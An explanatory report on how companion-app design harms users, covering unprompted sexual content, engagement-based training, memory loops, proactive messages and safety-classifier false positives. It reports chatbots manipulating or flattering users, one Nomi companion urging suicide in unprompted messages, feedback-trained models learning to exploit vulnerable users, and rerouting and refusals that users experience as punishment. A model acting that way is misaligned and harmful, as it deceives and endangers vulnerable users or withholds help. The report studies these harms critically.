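# Harms to Users from the Design of AI Companion Apps

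## Companion apps, harm, and the two explanations

An AI companion app is a chatbot marketed for an ongoing personal relationship, as a friend, a romantic partner or someone to talk to. Replika, Nomi and Character.AI are among the best known. Many people enjoy these products, but some are hurt by them, in different ways. *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (Eom, Renner and Chinn, 2026) describes an interviewee who had set up a Nomi companion as a kind of mirror for working through emotions. After a couple of weeks, it began sending unprompted messages about a lactation fetish, and neither customer support nor tricks from Reddit stopped them. Another interviewee, a paying OpenAI customer, mentioned a feeling and got a reply in a noticeably different tone with a blue badge underneath. "It feels like a punishment," this user told the researchers.

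The Nomi messages are unprompted content, meaning messages, images or storylines that the user neither asked for nor steered towards. The OpenAI customer ran into a safety intervention, which is any step a product takes because its software rates a user or message as risky, such as a refusal, crisis referral, warning or age check. This intervention was rerouting, in which a classifier (a program that sorts messages into categories) flags a message and the conversation passes to a more cautious model. If the person was in no danger, the flag was a false positive.

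ChatGPT is a general-purpose chatbot that some people use as a companion. It is not strictly a companion app, because OpenAI did not build it mainly for companionship. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) distinguishes companions from tools by their purpose: a companion is meant to bind one particular user to it through a lasting shared history, while a tool's relationship with its user is more like a shopkeeper's with a customer. In practice, people often use tools as companions, and much of the evidence about companionship comes from general-purpose chatbots.

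### Who uses them

The newest large survey, conducted by Gallup and dated November 2026, covered more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. In it, 33% said they had used AI as a companion, as Gault (2026) reported in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*. About 93% of the whole sample had at least one strong in-person friendship, so most of those who had used AI as a companion had one too. Almost half of the Australians with an AI companion rated the relationship as high quality, compared with 12% in Poland. In most countries, the most common rating was in the middle of the scale.

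Among American adults who use the internet, 27% have social or emotional interactions with AI, according to Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’* (2026). A third of that group, or roughly one in eleven adult internet users, regard the bot as a friend. For *The Rise of AI Companions*, Rainie and Husser (2026) surveyed 1,000 of these companion users in May 2026, with a margin of error of 3.68 points.

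Neither survey specifically counts users of companion apps. Elon University asked about ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot, and Gallup asked about AI in general. The results also depend a good deal on how the question is worded. *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 survey of 1,060 American teenagers in which 72% had tried an AI companion at least once and 52% were regular users, but only 33% used one for social purposes such as friendship, romance or practising conversation.

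The market for dedicated apps is smaller but has grown fast, from 16 active apps in 2022 to 86 in 2024 and 337 by July 2025. *Counterfeit Companionship* (Claypool, 2026), a study for the American consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, cites data from the analytics firm Appfigures showing that people downloaded these apps 118 million times in 2024. About two-thirds of the users were male, and 65% were between 18 and 24. The data exclude everyone under 18, which is a serious gap given how many teenagers report using companions.

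### How they earn money

Appfigures expected the apps to take in a little over $120 million in 2025, or about a dollar for each of the previous year's downloads. The revenue therefore probably comes from a minority of the people who install a companion app.

Companion apps make money mainly from subscriptions. Replika and Kindroid charge for better memory, unlimited messages or sexual content, and Character.AI charges for memory, faster replies, newer models and chats without advertising. Eom and colleagues argue that such companies really sell continuity, since customers have to keep paying to keep the relationship as it was. In-app currency is the second source of income. All five apps that Rauh and colleagues inspected (Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi) use virtual coins or something like them, which make it harder to tell how much real money a person has spent. Linky lets users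 gamble the currency on randomly drawn cards. Advertising is a third source, and HiWaifu plays a full-screen video ad every time a user opens a chat.

Claypool concludes that companies have a strong incentive to maximise users, time and personal disclosure. That seems right for apps funded by advertising, but it is less obvious for apps that charge a flat subscription, because every message costs the company money to generate and a subscriber who chats little is a good customer. It is safer to infer that a subscription business wants to keep its subscribers. That incentive can still lead to bad design, but it is different from an incentive to maximise the time they spend chatting.

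### What the product consists of

The user sees one character. Behind it are several layers, each of which the company can alter separately.

A companion app is built on a language model, a program that has learned from very large amounts of text how to continue a conversation. The software places persona instructions before the chat, describing the character's name, temperament and backstory, and the model more or less follows them. The model keeps nothing between conversations by itself, so a memory layer stores earlier messages or notes about the user and feeds some of them back in. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* treats this layer as critical for a companion and optional for a tool. Notifications bring the user back to the app. A paywall determines which features, and sometimes which model, a person gets. The safety system checks messages to and from the model and can block or reroute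 them.

A design choice, then, is anything the company decides about any of this, including how it trains the model, what it charges and when it releases an update. The layers matter because the same symptom can have several causes. Nobody can tell from the chat window whether the Nomi companion's fixation came from the model's training, its persona, a memory layer that kept feeding the theme back, or something in the user's own messages that the user never noticed.

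This section uses two terms for design choices, "dark pattern" and "anthropomorphic design". A dark pattern is an interface that steers choices or information in ways that benefit the company and harm the user, such as a large "subscribe" button beside a tiny "X". Rauh and colleagues take this definition from earlier work by Mathur, Kshirsagar and Mayer. It doesn't require intent, so an inspector can identify a dark pattern without proving a motive. Anthropomorphic design presents the chatbot as having feelings, a body, a past or a life of its own. Rauh and colleagues sort it into five categories: characters that seem to act in the physical world, those with inner states such as hunger or sadness, those with a personal history, those that claim to understand the user's emotions, and other cases. Replika, for example, includes a diary of what the character supposedly did and thought while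 the user was away.

### Irritation, risk and realized harm

Eom and colleagues build on research into adolescents who receive sexual messages online to distinguish three grades of bad experience. The mildest is irritation, the ordinary annoyance of a clumsy interface or a late feature. Risk of harm is a condition that may lead to injury later, such as growing dependence or a weakening grip on reality. The injury may fall on someone else, such as a partner who gets less and less attention. Realized harm is injury or distress that has already happened.

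One interviewee had lasting nightmares after companions brought up sexual violence without warning, which is realized harm on any reading. The blue badge is harder to classify. Eom and colleagues count it as realized harm, but they chose to treat their interviewees as the authority on their own experience, and a sceptic could fairly call the episode irritation with a paid service. Much depends on what the user did afterwards. A user who stops mentioning low moods to anyone, for fear of being flagged again, has lost something, whereas one who shrugs and carries on has only been annoyed.

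### Product or user

Raedler, Swaroop and Pan (2025), in *AI Companions Are Not the Solution to Loneliness*, put the blame on the product. They treat the harms of companions as a technological problem and argue that many are foreseeable and preventable consequences of how developers build them. They pick out four design choices, which Iyer (2025) describes in *New Research Sheds Light on AI ‘Companions’*:

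- Anthropomorphism, for example a customised human voice or a visual avatar.
- Sycophancy. Developers use reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards some replies over others, so that the companion consistently affirms what the user does, feels and thinks.
- Mutual self-disclosure. According to social penetration theory in psychology, people grow close by revealing things about themselves. The companion draws out confidences and answers with an invented past of its own.
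- Gamification and addictive design: small purchases, rewards for chatting daily, a partner who is available at any hour.

This is a persuasive account of how people become dependent, but it fits the two opening cases less well. A companion tuned to agree with its user should have dropped the fetish when the user first objected, and the blue badge came from a part of the product meant to reduce risk rather than deepen attachment. If the product is at fault in those cases, the faults include poor control over the model and clumsy safety measures as well as the pursuit of engagement.

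The rival user-psychology explanation attributes harm mainly to users' existing loneliness, mental illness, or anxious attachment style, meaning a persistent fear that others will leave. The best argument for it is that many people use the same apps without trouble. *The Heterogeneous Effects of AI Companionship*, by Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes, surveyed 404 regular users of companion chatbots and found that the amount of use did not directly predict loneliness, but that neuroticism, social network size and problematic use mattered. Replika's own research, which Claypool cites from a Harvard Business School case study, found that heavy users tended to be struggling already, with bipolar disorder, trauma, divorce or a lost job.

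That last finding supports both explanations, since a company that knows its keenest customers are fragile is designing for fragile people. Muldoon and Parke (2025) combine the two in *Cruel companionship*, arguing that design that seeks to maximise engagement can exploit the loneliness of certain users. Eom and colleagues warn that the user-psychology explanation tends to lead to responsibilization, their term for making individuals answerable for outcomes shaped by conditions they do not control. An example is a company that advertises emotional connection but disclaims responsibility for emotional results. Their warning about blame is a good one, but it is not evidence that a given harm came from the product, or a reason to dismiss data about users.

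Two comparisons can help separate the effects of an app's design from those of its users' traits. The first varies the design while keeping the users similar, either by randomly assigning people to a warm or neutral chatbot or by following the same customers through an update. If distress changes with the design, the design contributed to it. The second compares users of the same app. If nearly all the people who get worse were lonely when they arrived, then traits matter. This comparison is imperfect because memory and customisation give each user a somewhat different product. Both explanations can be true at once, and when a feature hurts only lonely people, it makes little sense to split the harm into percentages.

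The Nomi user encountered unwanted sexual content on several platforms. The common factor could be the user or similarities between the apps, and a single case does little to settle which. It also helps to ask separately why something happened and why it hurt. Loneliness does not explain why a chatbot brings up a fetish, though it may well explain why losing that chatbot is so painful.

Any judgment of the apps' design has to consider their benefits. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) reports that short sessions, about 15 minutes over the course of a week, reduced loneliness more than watching YouTube videos did. In a survey of 1,000 students who used Replika, 3% credited it with halting their suicidal thoughts. Claypool reports both results and says nobody should dismiss them outright, which carries some weight coming from a critic of the industry.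 Safety interventions also deserve fair consideration, because without any, a suicidal person would be left alone with a character built to agree.

No single kind of evidence covers all of this. Engineering accounts explain how a model can drift into sexual material or why a classifier flags a harmless remark, but not how often this harms users. Interviews show what an episode meant to the person and what preceded it, but not how common such episodes are. Reviews and shared chats are far more numerous, though they come from people who chose to post. A full chat log may show who raised a subject first. Inspectors can document what an app shows a new customer, but not how that customer reacts. Experiments are the most direct way to vary the design, but they usually last a few weeks at most and often involve people who don't already have a companion. A change to a live product affects existing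 users, but it reaches them all at once, without a control group. Surveys are good for comparing users but poor for separating cause from effect. Gallup found more loneliness among young people with AI companions and could not determine which came first. Lawsuits can bring out internal company documents that researchers would not otherwise see, but they nearly always concern the worst cases.

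## How apps produce content users did not ask for

When a user writes to a companion, the app combines text from several sources, uses a language model to generate one or more possible replies, and sends one of them. Unwanted content can enter at each step. Some of it comes from features the company built deliberately, and some is a side effect of how the company trained the model.

### From message to reply

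Engineers call the assembled text the prompt, and the user's latest message is usually a small part of it. On Chai, a companion app with millions of daily users, each character consists of a name, a persona and an example conversation, according to Chaiverse's *Prompt Guiding Explained*, a guide for outside developers who submit models to the app. One model drives millions of these characters, most of them written by other users. Character.AI's prompts include the character, the type of chat, attributes of the user, pinned memories, the whole conversation history and any experiments the company is running, according to Groeneveld's *在 Character.AI 的提示词设计*, a Chinese translation of a Character.AI engineering post. WaifuStack's *prompt engineering for immersive roleplay*, a post on a small developer's blog, describes rebuilding the prompt for every message from about twenty sources, including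 an affection score and the character's current outfit.

Some of the text that shapes a reply comes from neither the company nor the person chatting. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) found popular bots written with harmful premises, including one whose character is looking for a suicide partner. An adult who picks such a bot has arguably asked for the content it produces. That is harder to say of a child, and many of these sites check age with only a tickbox.

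The model then drafts a reply. It chooses words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different drafts. An app can request several, score them with a second program called a reward model, and send the one with the highest score. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) describe how Chai did this with four drafts.

Ranking drafts with a reward model can make rare content more common. If, hypothetically, 2% of the drafts for some prompt turn sexual, a user shown a single draft sees a sexual reply 2% of the time. If the app generates four independent drafts and the reward model ranks sexual ones first, the chance rises to nearly 8% (1 − 0.98⁴), and with sixteen drafts it is about 28%. If the reward model always ranks sexual drafts last, a user sees one only when every draft is sexual, which with four drafts would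 happen about once in six million replies. How often users see such content can therefore depend heavily on what the company trains its reward model to rank highly.

According to an undated company post, Replika's safety system sorts messages from both the user and the model into five classes: safe, unsafe, romantic, insult and self-harm. For self-harm, it replaces the model's words with replies that staff selected in advance. Each reply the app sends becomes part of the conversation history and can influence everything that comes after.

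### Training on fiction and role-play

Chai started from GPT-J, an openly available model, and trained it further on novels and other literature because, according to Irvine and colleagues, ordinary dialogue data had made the chatbot bland. Replika's post mentions more than 100 million dialogues, originally from open web data. Neither account gives the share of sexual or violent text in the data.

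A model trained on novels will probably push a scene forward as novels do, sometimes towards sex or violence. This is a plausible source of unprompted content, but the evidence is indirect. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026), a study of Character.AI, reports that a small group of Reddit users were surprised or annoyed by how easily bots turned to sexual role-play. One user guessed, without seeing the training data, that it included fan fiction with dubious consent. Complaints about too little sexual content were far more common, so a company that removed all sexual content would disappoint many of its customers.

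There is better documentation of how romantic conversations can become over-represented in training by accident. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained the model behind the user-made characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team wanted to train the model on conversations it handled badly, and the usual method is to pick those with the lowest reward scores. But long conversations got low scores whatever their quality, so this method over-represented role-play and romantic prompts fourfold. The team noticed and switched to prompts for which the scores of the model's different drafts varied widely. A less careful company could have trained heavily on romance without intending to. Nie and colleagues did not test whether that would have made the model more romantic with users who did not want romance.

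### Training on what keeps people talking

Chai's 2023 paper is the clearest early account of engagement as a training signal. Paying people to judge replies is slow and expensive, so the company used its customers' behaviour. In the simplest version, a reply counted as good if the user wrote anything back, and the reward model estimated the probability of that:

R(reply) = P(user continues | reply, conversation so far)

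A stricter version required two further messages. Another counted a reply as bad if the user pressed the button to regenerate it, and a third used star ratings. Chai tested the results in A/B tests, in which a company randomly gives different customers different versions. Average conversation length rose by up to 70%. In a thirty-day comparison, Irvine and colleagues reported these changes against the same chatbot without a reward model:

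| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Users still active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not regenerate the reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Avoiding replies that users rejected had little effect on chat length, but it increased the number of returning users about twice as much as rewarding replies that kept users chatting. The signals grouped under "engagement" therefore have different effects, and a business that wants to keep its subscribers has some reason to take their dislikes into account.

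The continuation signal can count an objectionable reply as a success, because a user who types "stop talking about that" has continued the conversation. If the user objects twice, the reply also passes the stricter test. The regenerate button catches some of these cases, but only when users press it instead of arguing.

Chai later judged its models by retention and by the average time each visiting user spent (*Blending Is All You Need*, 2024). More recently, the company has centred its publicity on safety. It announced a "deliberate pivot" to guardrails, including measures on suicide and self-harm, though this comes from a press release rather than from test results (Chai AI, 2026).

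In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested how far training a model on user feedback can go wrong. They started with a small safety-trained model. In each round, other language models played users and rated its replies thumbs up or down, and the researchers retrained it on those votes. Some of the simulated users wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and gave a thumbs up to replies that supported it. Within a few rounds, the model was encouraging them. When the researchers made only 2% of the users susceptible in this way, with backstories that implied gullibility or dependence on the chatbot, the model still learned to encourage those users while giving everyone else proper advice.

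The remedies did not work well. Adding ordinary safety data barely reduced the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on safety tests. Using another model to filter out bad conversations helped more, though it sometimes led to subtler manipulation. The experiment was simulated, and the users in the therapy conversations brought up the harmful wish themselves. It therefore shows how training can teach a model to exploit a user's existing vulnerability and amplify a theme the user has raised, but not how a model comes to introduce one.

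Short-term approval is a poor guide in other settings too. In *RLHS* (2025), people who used a model trained on immediate ratings became much less satisfied once they learned how their decisions had turned out. But user feedback can also improve a model. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) describes methods for training on ordinary conversations, and human judges preferred the resulting models to the original in more than 70% of comparisons.

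Meta's newer practice is more cautious than Chai's was. Nie and colleagues tried predicting whether a user would continue the chat within ten minutes or give a thumbs up, and found that both signals were easy to game. Users often gave a thumbs up at the end of a chat, when the bot was flattering them, so the signal rewarded flattery. The predictors could also base a reply's score on the type of conversation, such as romantic role-play, rather than on the reply itself. The team stopped training directly on these signals but still used them to choose among example replies. The main signal came from trained annotators, who compared replies for how engaging they were.

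The goal was still engagement, which seven of eight versions increased in week-long A/B tests, with gains of up to 8.8% in how regularly people used the characters and 19.4% in how much they used them. The paper's main response metrics cover refusals, preachiness, emojis and formatting, but not unwanted romantic or sexual advances.

A company can also select for engagement without training on it. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (Li, Nath et al., 2026) describes a classifier at Meta that predicts whether a user will return within six hours. Meta uses it to decide which model versions and system prompts (standing instructions to the model) to test live. The product is a general assistant, but the method could also be used for companion apps.

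None of these engineering papers measured whether engagement-based training causes unprompted sexual content. Training on retention should discourage advances that drive users away. But retention is averaged across all users, so if most enjoy flirting and a few hate it, training would still favour flirting. This could explain why the same app gets complaints about both too much and too little flirting, though that is an inference.

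### Memories that feed a theme back

Nomi tells prospective customers in its app-store text that the more they interact, the more their companion learns about them. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) includes an example of instructions for this kind of learning. A model receives the old memory and the latest dialogue and combines them into an updated profile of the user's personality, in no more than twenty sentences. The next prompt includes that profile.

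If a companion raises a fetish and the user objects at length, the memory software may record it as something the two often discuss. The fetish then appears in every later prompt, and each new argument makes the software more likely to keep it there. This could explain why complaints from the Nomi user in the previous section changed nothing, but no published log shows that it happened in that case.

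Research shows that stored memories influence responses to which they are irrelevant. *PersistBench* (2026) defines one form of this, memory-induced sycophancy, in which a stored belief or trait pushes the model towards agreeing with the user on a question where it should be irrelevant. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) found more sycophancy with three memory systems than when the model was simply given the earlier conversation. Much of the increase came from the step that extracts memories from the chat. A plausible reason is that a short note includes the claim but omits the doubts around it.

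*OP-Bench* (2026) found that more sophisticated memory systems tended to insert personal details into replies more often. Turning memory on also made the language more deferential across simulated users with very different backgrounds, which suggests that the cause is the design rather than one type of user. Companion users notice milder forms of the problem. In *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), an interviewee described a companion that interrupted a life-or-death scene in a role-play to soothe a fear of thunder saved in its memory. The paper proposes five checks before an app uses a memory.

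These studies concern agreement and misplaced personal details, not sexual themes. The nearest evidence on amplification comes from an experiment by Nie and colleagues, who removed emojis from everything the reward model saw so that it could not reward them. The chatbot's average still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 emojis per reply during training, because it copied emojis from the conversations it was trained on. Sexual themes could plausibly spread from old replies to new ones in the same way, though emojis are much simpler to copy.

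### Messages the app sends first

Some apps are designed to produce content users did not request. Meta trained its characters to produce images unprompted when a picture might enrich the chat, and Nie and colleagues call this the main reason engagement increased in the version that introduced it. Other apps message users who are not chatting. According to *Nomi.AI*, a guide from Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, Nomi users can turn on "proactive" messages, and the companion may then describe something it supposedly did while they were away.

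WaifuStack's *proactive ai making characters message first* explains that when a character messages first, the text has to stand on its own because there is no user message to respond to. It also describes a separate system that follows up when someone goes silent mid-conversation. A safety filter that looks for signs of distress in what the user has just typed has nothing to examine when the character messages first, so the app has to check the outgoing text and the stored history it draws on.

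*An AI chatbot told a user how to kill himself* (Guo, 2025), published in MIT Technology Review, describes the best-known failure, which involved Nomi. Al Nowatzki, a podcaster who pushes chatbots into absurd situations to see what happens, had led his companion through a story in which it died and spoke to him from the afterlife, and it eventually encouraged him to kill himself. He was never at risk. He wondered whether his plot or the personality he had chosen was responsible, so he started again with a new companion on default settings. When he talked about despair and suicidal thoughts, the new companion recommended suicide within six prompts. He had also switched on proactive messaging, and the next day he found two new messages, both urging him to go through with it.

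Nowatzki had brought up suicide and turned on the feature that lets the app message him first, so the theme was not strictly unprompted. But he had not asked for encouragement the following day, and the app sent it without a new message from him. The second time, he used the default settings, so his choice of personality cannot explain the messages. The company intended the app to send messages, but nothing suggests it intended them to encourage suicide. Most likely the software generated them from the recent conversation, which was mostly about suicide. Glimpse AI, which makes Nomi, did not answer Guo's questions about the feature.

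This was one tester's experience, so it doesn't show how often this happens. But Guo found other users on Nomi's Discord server who reported that their companions had brought up suicide, the earliest in 2023. In that earliest case, the companion backed down when the user pressed it.

### Sexual teasers and the paywall

Some Replika reviewers describe a companion that turns sexual and then asks for payment to continue. *AI-induced sexual harassment* (2025) documents these complaints and also found that 13.2% of the users studied reported unwanted photo exchanges. Many of the reviewers concluded that the company was baiting them.

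They may be right, but a teaser can also arise without anyone planning it. If the model tends to flirt and the company charges for sexual content, a free user will run into the paywall just after the flirting starts. Replika says in its post that it tags romantic messages and adjusts its response partly according to the user's relationship with the companion, so the software can detect when flirting starts. Deliberate baiting would require more, such as an instruction to flirt with people who haven't paid, or a reward model trained on purchases. CHAI's *Applied Research* page lists monetization among the metrics that better AI improves. This shows that the company tracks revenue when it changes its models, but not that it trains them to tease.

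A company could find out whether its app uses unprompted sexual messages to sell subscriptions by comparing how often companions send them to free and paying users who have never raised the subject. A much higher rate for free users would be hard to explain as an accident. Even if there were no such difference, the company chooses where to put the paywall and could stop the model from starting conversations that users would have to pay to finish.

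### "The user must have prompted it"

Developers respond to complaints about content by saying that the user steered the chatbot towards it. When Guo asked about Nowatzki's first companion, a Glimpse AI representative replied that "malicious users" might try to get round its "natural prosocial instincts". Replika argues more gently in its post that its model is built to align with the user and may agree with statements that people make out of anger, curiosity or a wish to manipulate it.

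Some content that seems unprompted may follow from what users wrote earlier. Language models continue the text already in the conversation, and Nowatzki had given his first companion a high sex drive and a bizarre plot. Users also forget what they typed weeks ago, and many want sexual or violent fiction. A screenshot that starts with the offending message is weak evidence that the user didn't prompt it, because it leaves out the earlier conversation.

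The answer does not hold for content that no user message could have caused, such as a harmful premise in a character someone else wrote. It is also vague about what counts as steering. A user who mentions despair has made suicide a likely topic but has not asked to be encouraged toward it. A user who objects to a fetish has put the word into the conversation history, but it would be absurd to treat the objection as a request. Even when a user starts a theme, the company decides how readily its model continues it, how long the app stores it, and whether the app can bring it up again unasked the next day.

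Logs could settle most individual cases. For each disputed message, an investigator would need:

- The complete prompt, with the origin and date of every stored memory.
- All the drafts, their scores, and the labels from any safety classifier.
- The version of the model and any experiment the user was part of.
- Whether the user's message or a timer set off the reply.
- Whether the account was free or paid, and which notifications were on.

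An investigator would first find where the fetish originally appeared and who introduced it. The investigator could then remove one element, such as a memory or a line of the persona, and rerun the same prompt many times, since replies vary at random. If the fetish disappears when a single stored note is removed, that note was making it recur. If it persists with an empty memory, a neutral persona and a harmless opening message, the likely source is the model's training.

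Users cannot see most of these records, and outside inspectors can see little more. *Examining Risks in the AI Companion Application Ecosystem* (Brigham, Qin and Kohno, 2026) covered 30 apps but examined only what their interfaces show. The companies hold the rest, so when a company blames the user, it is usually the only party able to check whether that is true.

With the 2023 paper, Chai publicly released a dataset of 50 million partial conversations. It includes whether the user regenerated a reply, how many messages followed, and any star rating. Researchers could use it to estimate how often the chatbot raised a sexual subject first and how users reacted. But the dataset leaves out the rejected drafts and their scores, so researchers could not tell why the app chose a particular reply.

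## How safety systems flag users, and how often they are wrong

Safety systems miss some users who are in danger and flag others who are only sad, flirtatious or fond of grim fiction. Some of these mistakes come from careless engineering. Others occur because users in danger are rare, so even a low error rate among everyone else can produce more false alarms than correct flags.

### Scores, thresholds and consequences

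A classifier scores a message or a stretch of conversation for a category such as self-harm. The company picks a threshold, and the software acts on anything that scores above it. A lower threshold flags more of the people who are at risk, but also more people who are not.

Engineers measure these systems by recall, the share of risky conversations that the system catches, and precision, the share of its flags that are right. In a footnote to *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI says it has to give up some precision: "To get useful recall, we have to tolerate some false positives."

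What a flag leads to is a separate decision. The options differ a great deal in weight, and a company can combine them:

- Crisis text, usually a helpline number. ChatGPT shows local helplines through a partner called ThroughLine, according to OpenAI.
- A refusal of the whole request or only its unsafe part.
- Rerouting.
- A visible badge, like the blue one that ChatGPT showed the paying customer.
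- Account limits, such as shorter sessions, blocked topics or no open-ended chat at all.
- An age check, with a selfie or an identity document.

### How ChatGPT reroutes conversations

OpenAI has described its rerouting in several posts but has not specified what triggers it. In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), published on 2 September, the company said it would soon send some conversations, such as those with signs of "acute distress", to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had picked. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering. In OpenAI's tests, they had followed safety guidelines more consistently and had been harder to persuade to break them.

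By the end of the month, the system was switching models in more kinds of conversation. Users of GPT-4o, an older model with a devoted following, had noticed the switches and complained. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, replied that the system may change models when a conversation touches on "sensitive and emotional topics" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). He wrote that the switches are temporary and made message by message, and that ChatGPT will name the active model when asked. Emotional topics include grief, romance and a bad day at work, so this goes well beyond acute distress, as The Decoder, a technology news site, pointed out.

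Users could not turn the rerouting off, and TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* reported that it was hard to tell when a switch had happened. If OpenAI hides the switch, paying customers feel deceived when they find out, but if it discloses the switch, they learn that software has classified them as fragile.

The switch can still help someone who is really at risk. Clinicians who compared answers for OpenAI in difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide found 52% fewer undesired answers from the updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. Their agreement on what a good answer was ranged from 71% to 77% across the mental-health categories.

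Since then, the system has started to carry information from one chat to another. In *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), OpenAI describes "safety summaries", short notes about earlier signs of danger that a separate model writes and the system keeps for a limited time. The summaries help because a question about medicine doses may look innocent without the context of an earlier conversation. With the default model of May 2026, they improved the rate of safe responses by 39% in suicide and self-harm tests that spanned several conversations.

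The notes averaged 4.34 out of 5 for factuality, so they are not always accurate, and a mistaken note could turn one false positive into several. OpenAI checked for side effects and found that users had no meaningful preference between ordinary chats with and without the notes. This is reassuring about the typical user, but less so about people who use ChatGPT as a companion, because their chats are a small part of the average. None of these posts gives a false-positive rate.

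### A million users

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It said this initial estimate might change significantly.

In a group of a million users, then, about 1,500 show such signs and 998,500 do not. If a system caught 95% of the 1,500 and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else (both rates are invented for this example), it would flag 1,425 people correctly, miss 75 and flag 9,985 wrongly. Only about one flag in eight would be correct, even though the system would classify about 99% of users correctly.

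The general formula, with *p* for the share of users who show signs, *r* for recall and *f* for the share of other users wrongly flagged, is:

precision = *pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Because *p* is tiny, nearly everything depends on *f*. Perfect recall would raise precision only from 12% to 13%, whereas cutting wrong flags to a tenth transforms it:

| Assumed share of other users wrongly flagged | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Precision |
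|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,425 | 49,925 | 3% |
| 1% | 1,425 | 9,985 | 12% |
| 0.1% | 1,425 | 999 | 59% |

A flag is less likely to be correct when a system judges single messages, as ChatGPT does when it reroutes. OpenAI found explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent in about 0.05% of messages. Under the same assumptions, that a system catches 95% of true cases and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, only about one in 22 flagged messages would be flagged correctly.

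Users who send more messages are also wrongly flagged more often. If a system wrongly flags only 0.1% of harmless messages and its errors are independent, someone who sends 200 harmless messages a week has about an 18% chance of being wrongly flagged at least once that week. The errors probably aren't independent, because they tend to follow topics and ways of writing, so some people would never be wrongly flagged and others would be flagged constantly.

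In this example, a "correct" flag means only that the conversation contained signs of suicidal planning, and most people who show those signs would not have gone on to harm themselves that week. Companion apps also have a different audience from ChatGPT. If 1.5% of an app's users showed these signs, ten times OpenAI's figure, 59% of flags would be correct instead of 12%, assuming the same 1% error rate. A share higher than OpenAI's is plausible, because Replika found that its heavy users were often already struggling. But the app would probably also have a higher rate of wrong flags, because its ordinary users talk more like people in trouble.

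### Why companion users set off the filters

Sad, intimate and sexual talk is normal in a relationship. "I can't live without you" might be a warning sign in a conversation about a practical task, but between a user and a companion it is often just affection. Users may also role-play murders, kidnappings and deathbed scenes. A classifier trained mostly on ordinary chatbot conversations will have been trained on relatively few examples of such language, and its designers may have had good reasons to treat it as suspicious.

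One user's test suggests that warmth alone may be enough to make ChatGPT switch models. In *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, a user called lex-au compared two requests to condense ChatGPT's previous reply. The selected model answered the plain request. The other request opened with "That's amazing, Nexus", using the name of the user's persona, and went to a model labelled gpt-5-chat-safety. Lex-au concludes that the router reacts to the relationship rather than the task. One pair of prompts cannot establish that, and nobody outside OpenAI can check it against the router's rules, but it fits Turley's description of a system that responds to emotional topics.

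OpenAI also treats attachment itself as a risk category, and now includes "emotional reliance" in its standard safety testing. It defines the concerning form as exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of real relationships, well-being or obligations. It found possible signs of this in 0.15% of weekly users, the same share as for suicidal planning. In the company's example, a user says they like talking to AI more than to real people. The model replies kindly that it is there to add to what people give the user, not replace them, and asks what makes talking to it feel easier.

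That is a decent reply to someone who is withdrawing from their friends, but it could feel like a rebuff to someone who has talked to the same companion every night for a year and also has a full social life. These users differ in their lives outside the chat, which the classifier can assess only from what they mention.

### When a wrong flag is worth it

Even a precision of one in eight can be acceptable. OpenAI compares its problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Doctors still use such tests because a second test is a small burden compared with an untreated disease.

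The same reasoning gives a rule for safety interventions. Let *P* be the probability that a particular user is at risk, C_false the cost of intervening with someone who is fine, and C_miss the cost of doing nothing for someone who is not. Intervening has an expected cost of (1 − *P*) × C_false, and doing nothing has an expected cost of *P* × C_miss. It is therefore worth intervening when:

*P* > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

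If a missed case is 100 times as bad as a wrong flag, intervening is justified when a user's chance of being at risk is above 1/101, or about 1%. The users flagged in the example have on average a 12% chance, well above that threshold. Intervening would be justified as long as a miss were more than about seven times as bad as a wrong flag, and few people would dispute that it is when the intervention is one line with a helpline number.

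A wrong flag does more harm when the intervention cuts someone off from a companion they rely on. If a miss is then only five times as bad as a wrong flag, the threshold for acting rises to 17%, and the same classifier is no longer accurate enough to justify acting on an average flag. The argument for tolerating false positives therefore supports light interventions, such as showing a helpline number, but not locking an account.

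The rule also assumes that the intervention works. If it prevents only a tenth of the harm, the 1% threshold becomes about 9%. If it harms the people at risk, no threshold can justify it, because even correct flags do damage. Ni and Yang (2025), in *Even GPT Can Reject Me*, argue that abrupt refusals can do this by leaving a distressed person feeling rejected or ashamed and less willing to look for help. Their viewpoint article presents no new data, so it establishes only that the possibility deserves testing.

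One proposed remedy is for the system to flag the risky message internally but keep talking. It would then acknowledge the feeling, explain in plain language that a safety rule might limit the topic, and offer a few choices, such as drafting a message to a friend or planning a call to a helpline. If this makes a wrong flag less unpleasant, the company can accept more wrong flags and so flag more people.

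A group of users with an average risk of 12% may include many whose own risk is close to zero, and the rule applies to each person separately. A company with well-calibrated scores could therefore show a helpline at a low score, switch models at a higher one, and restrict the account only on strong evidence.

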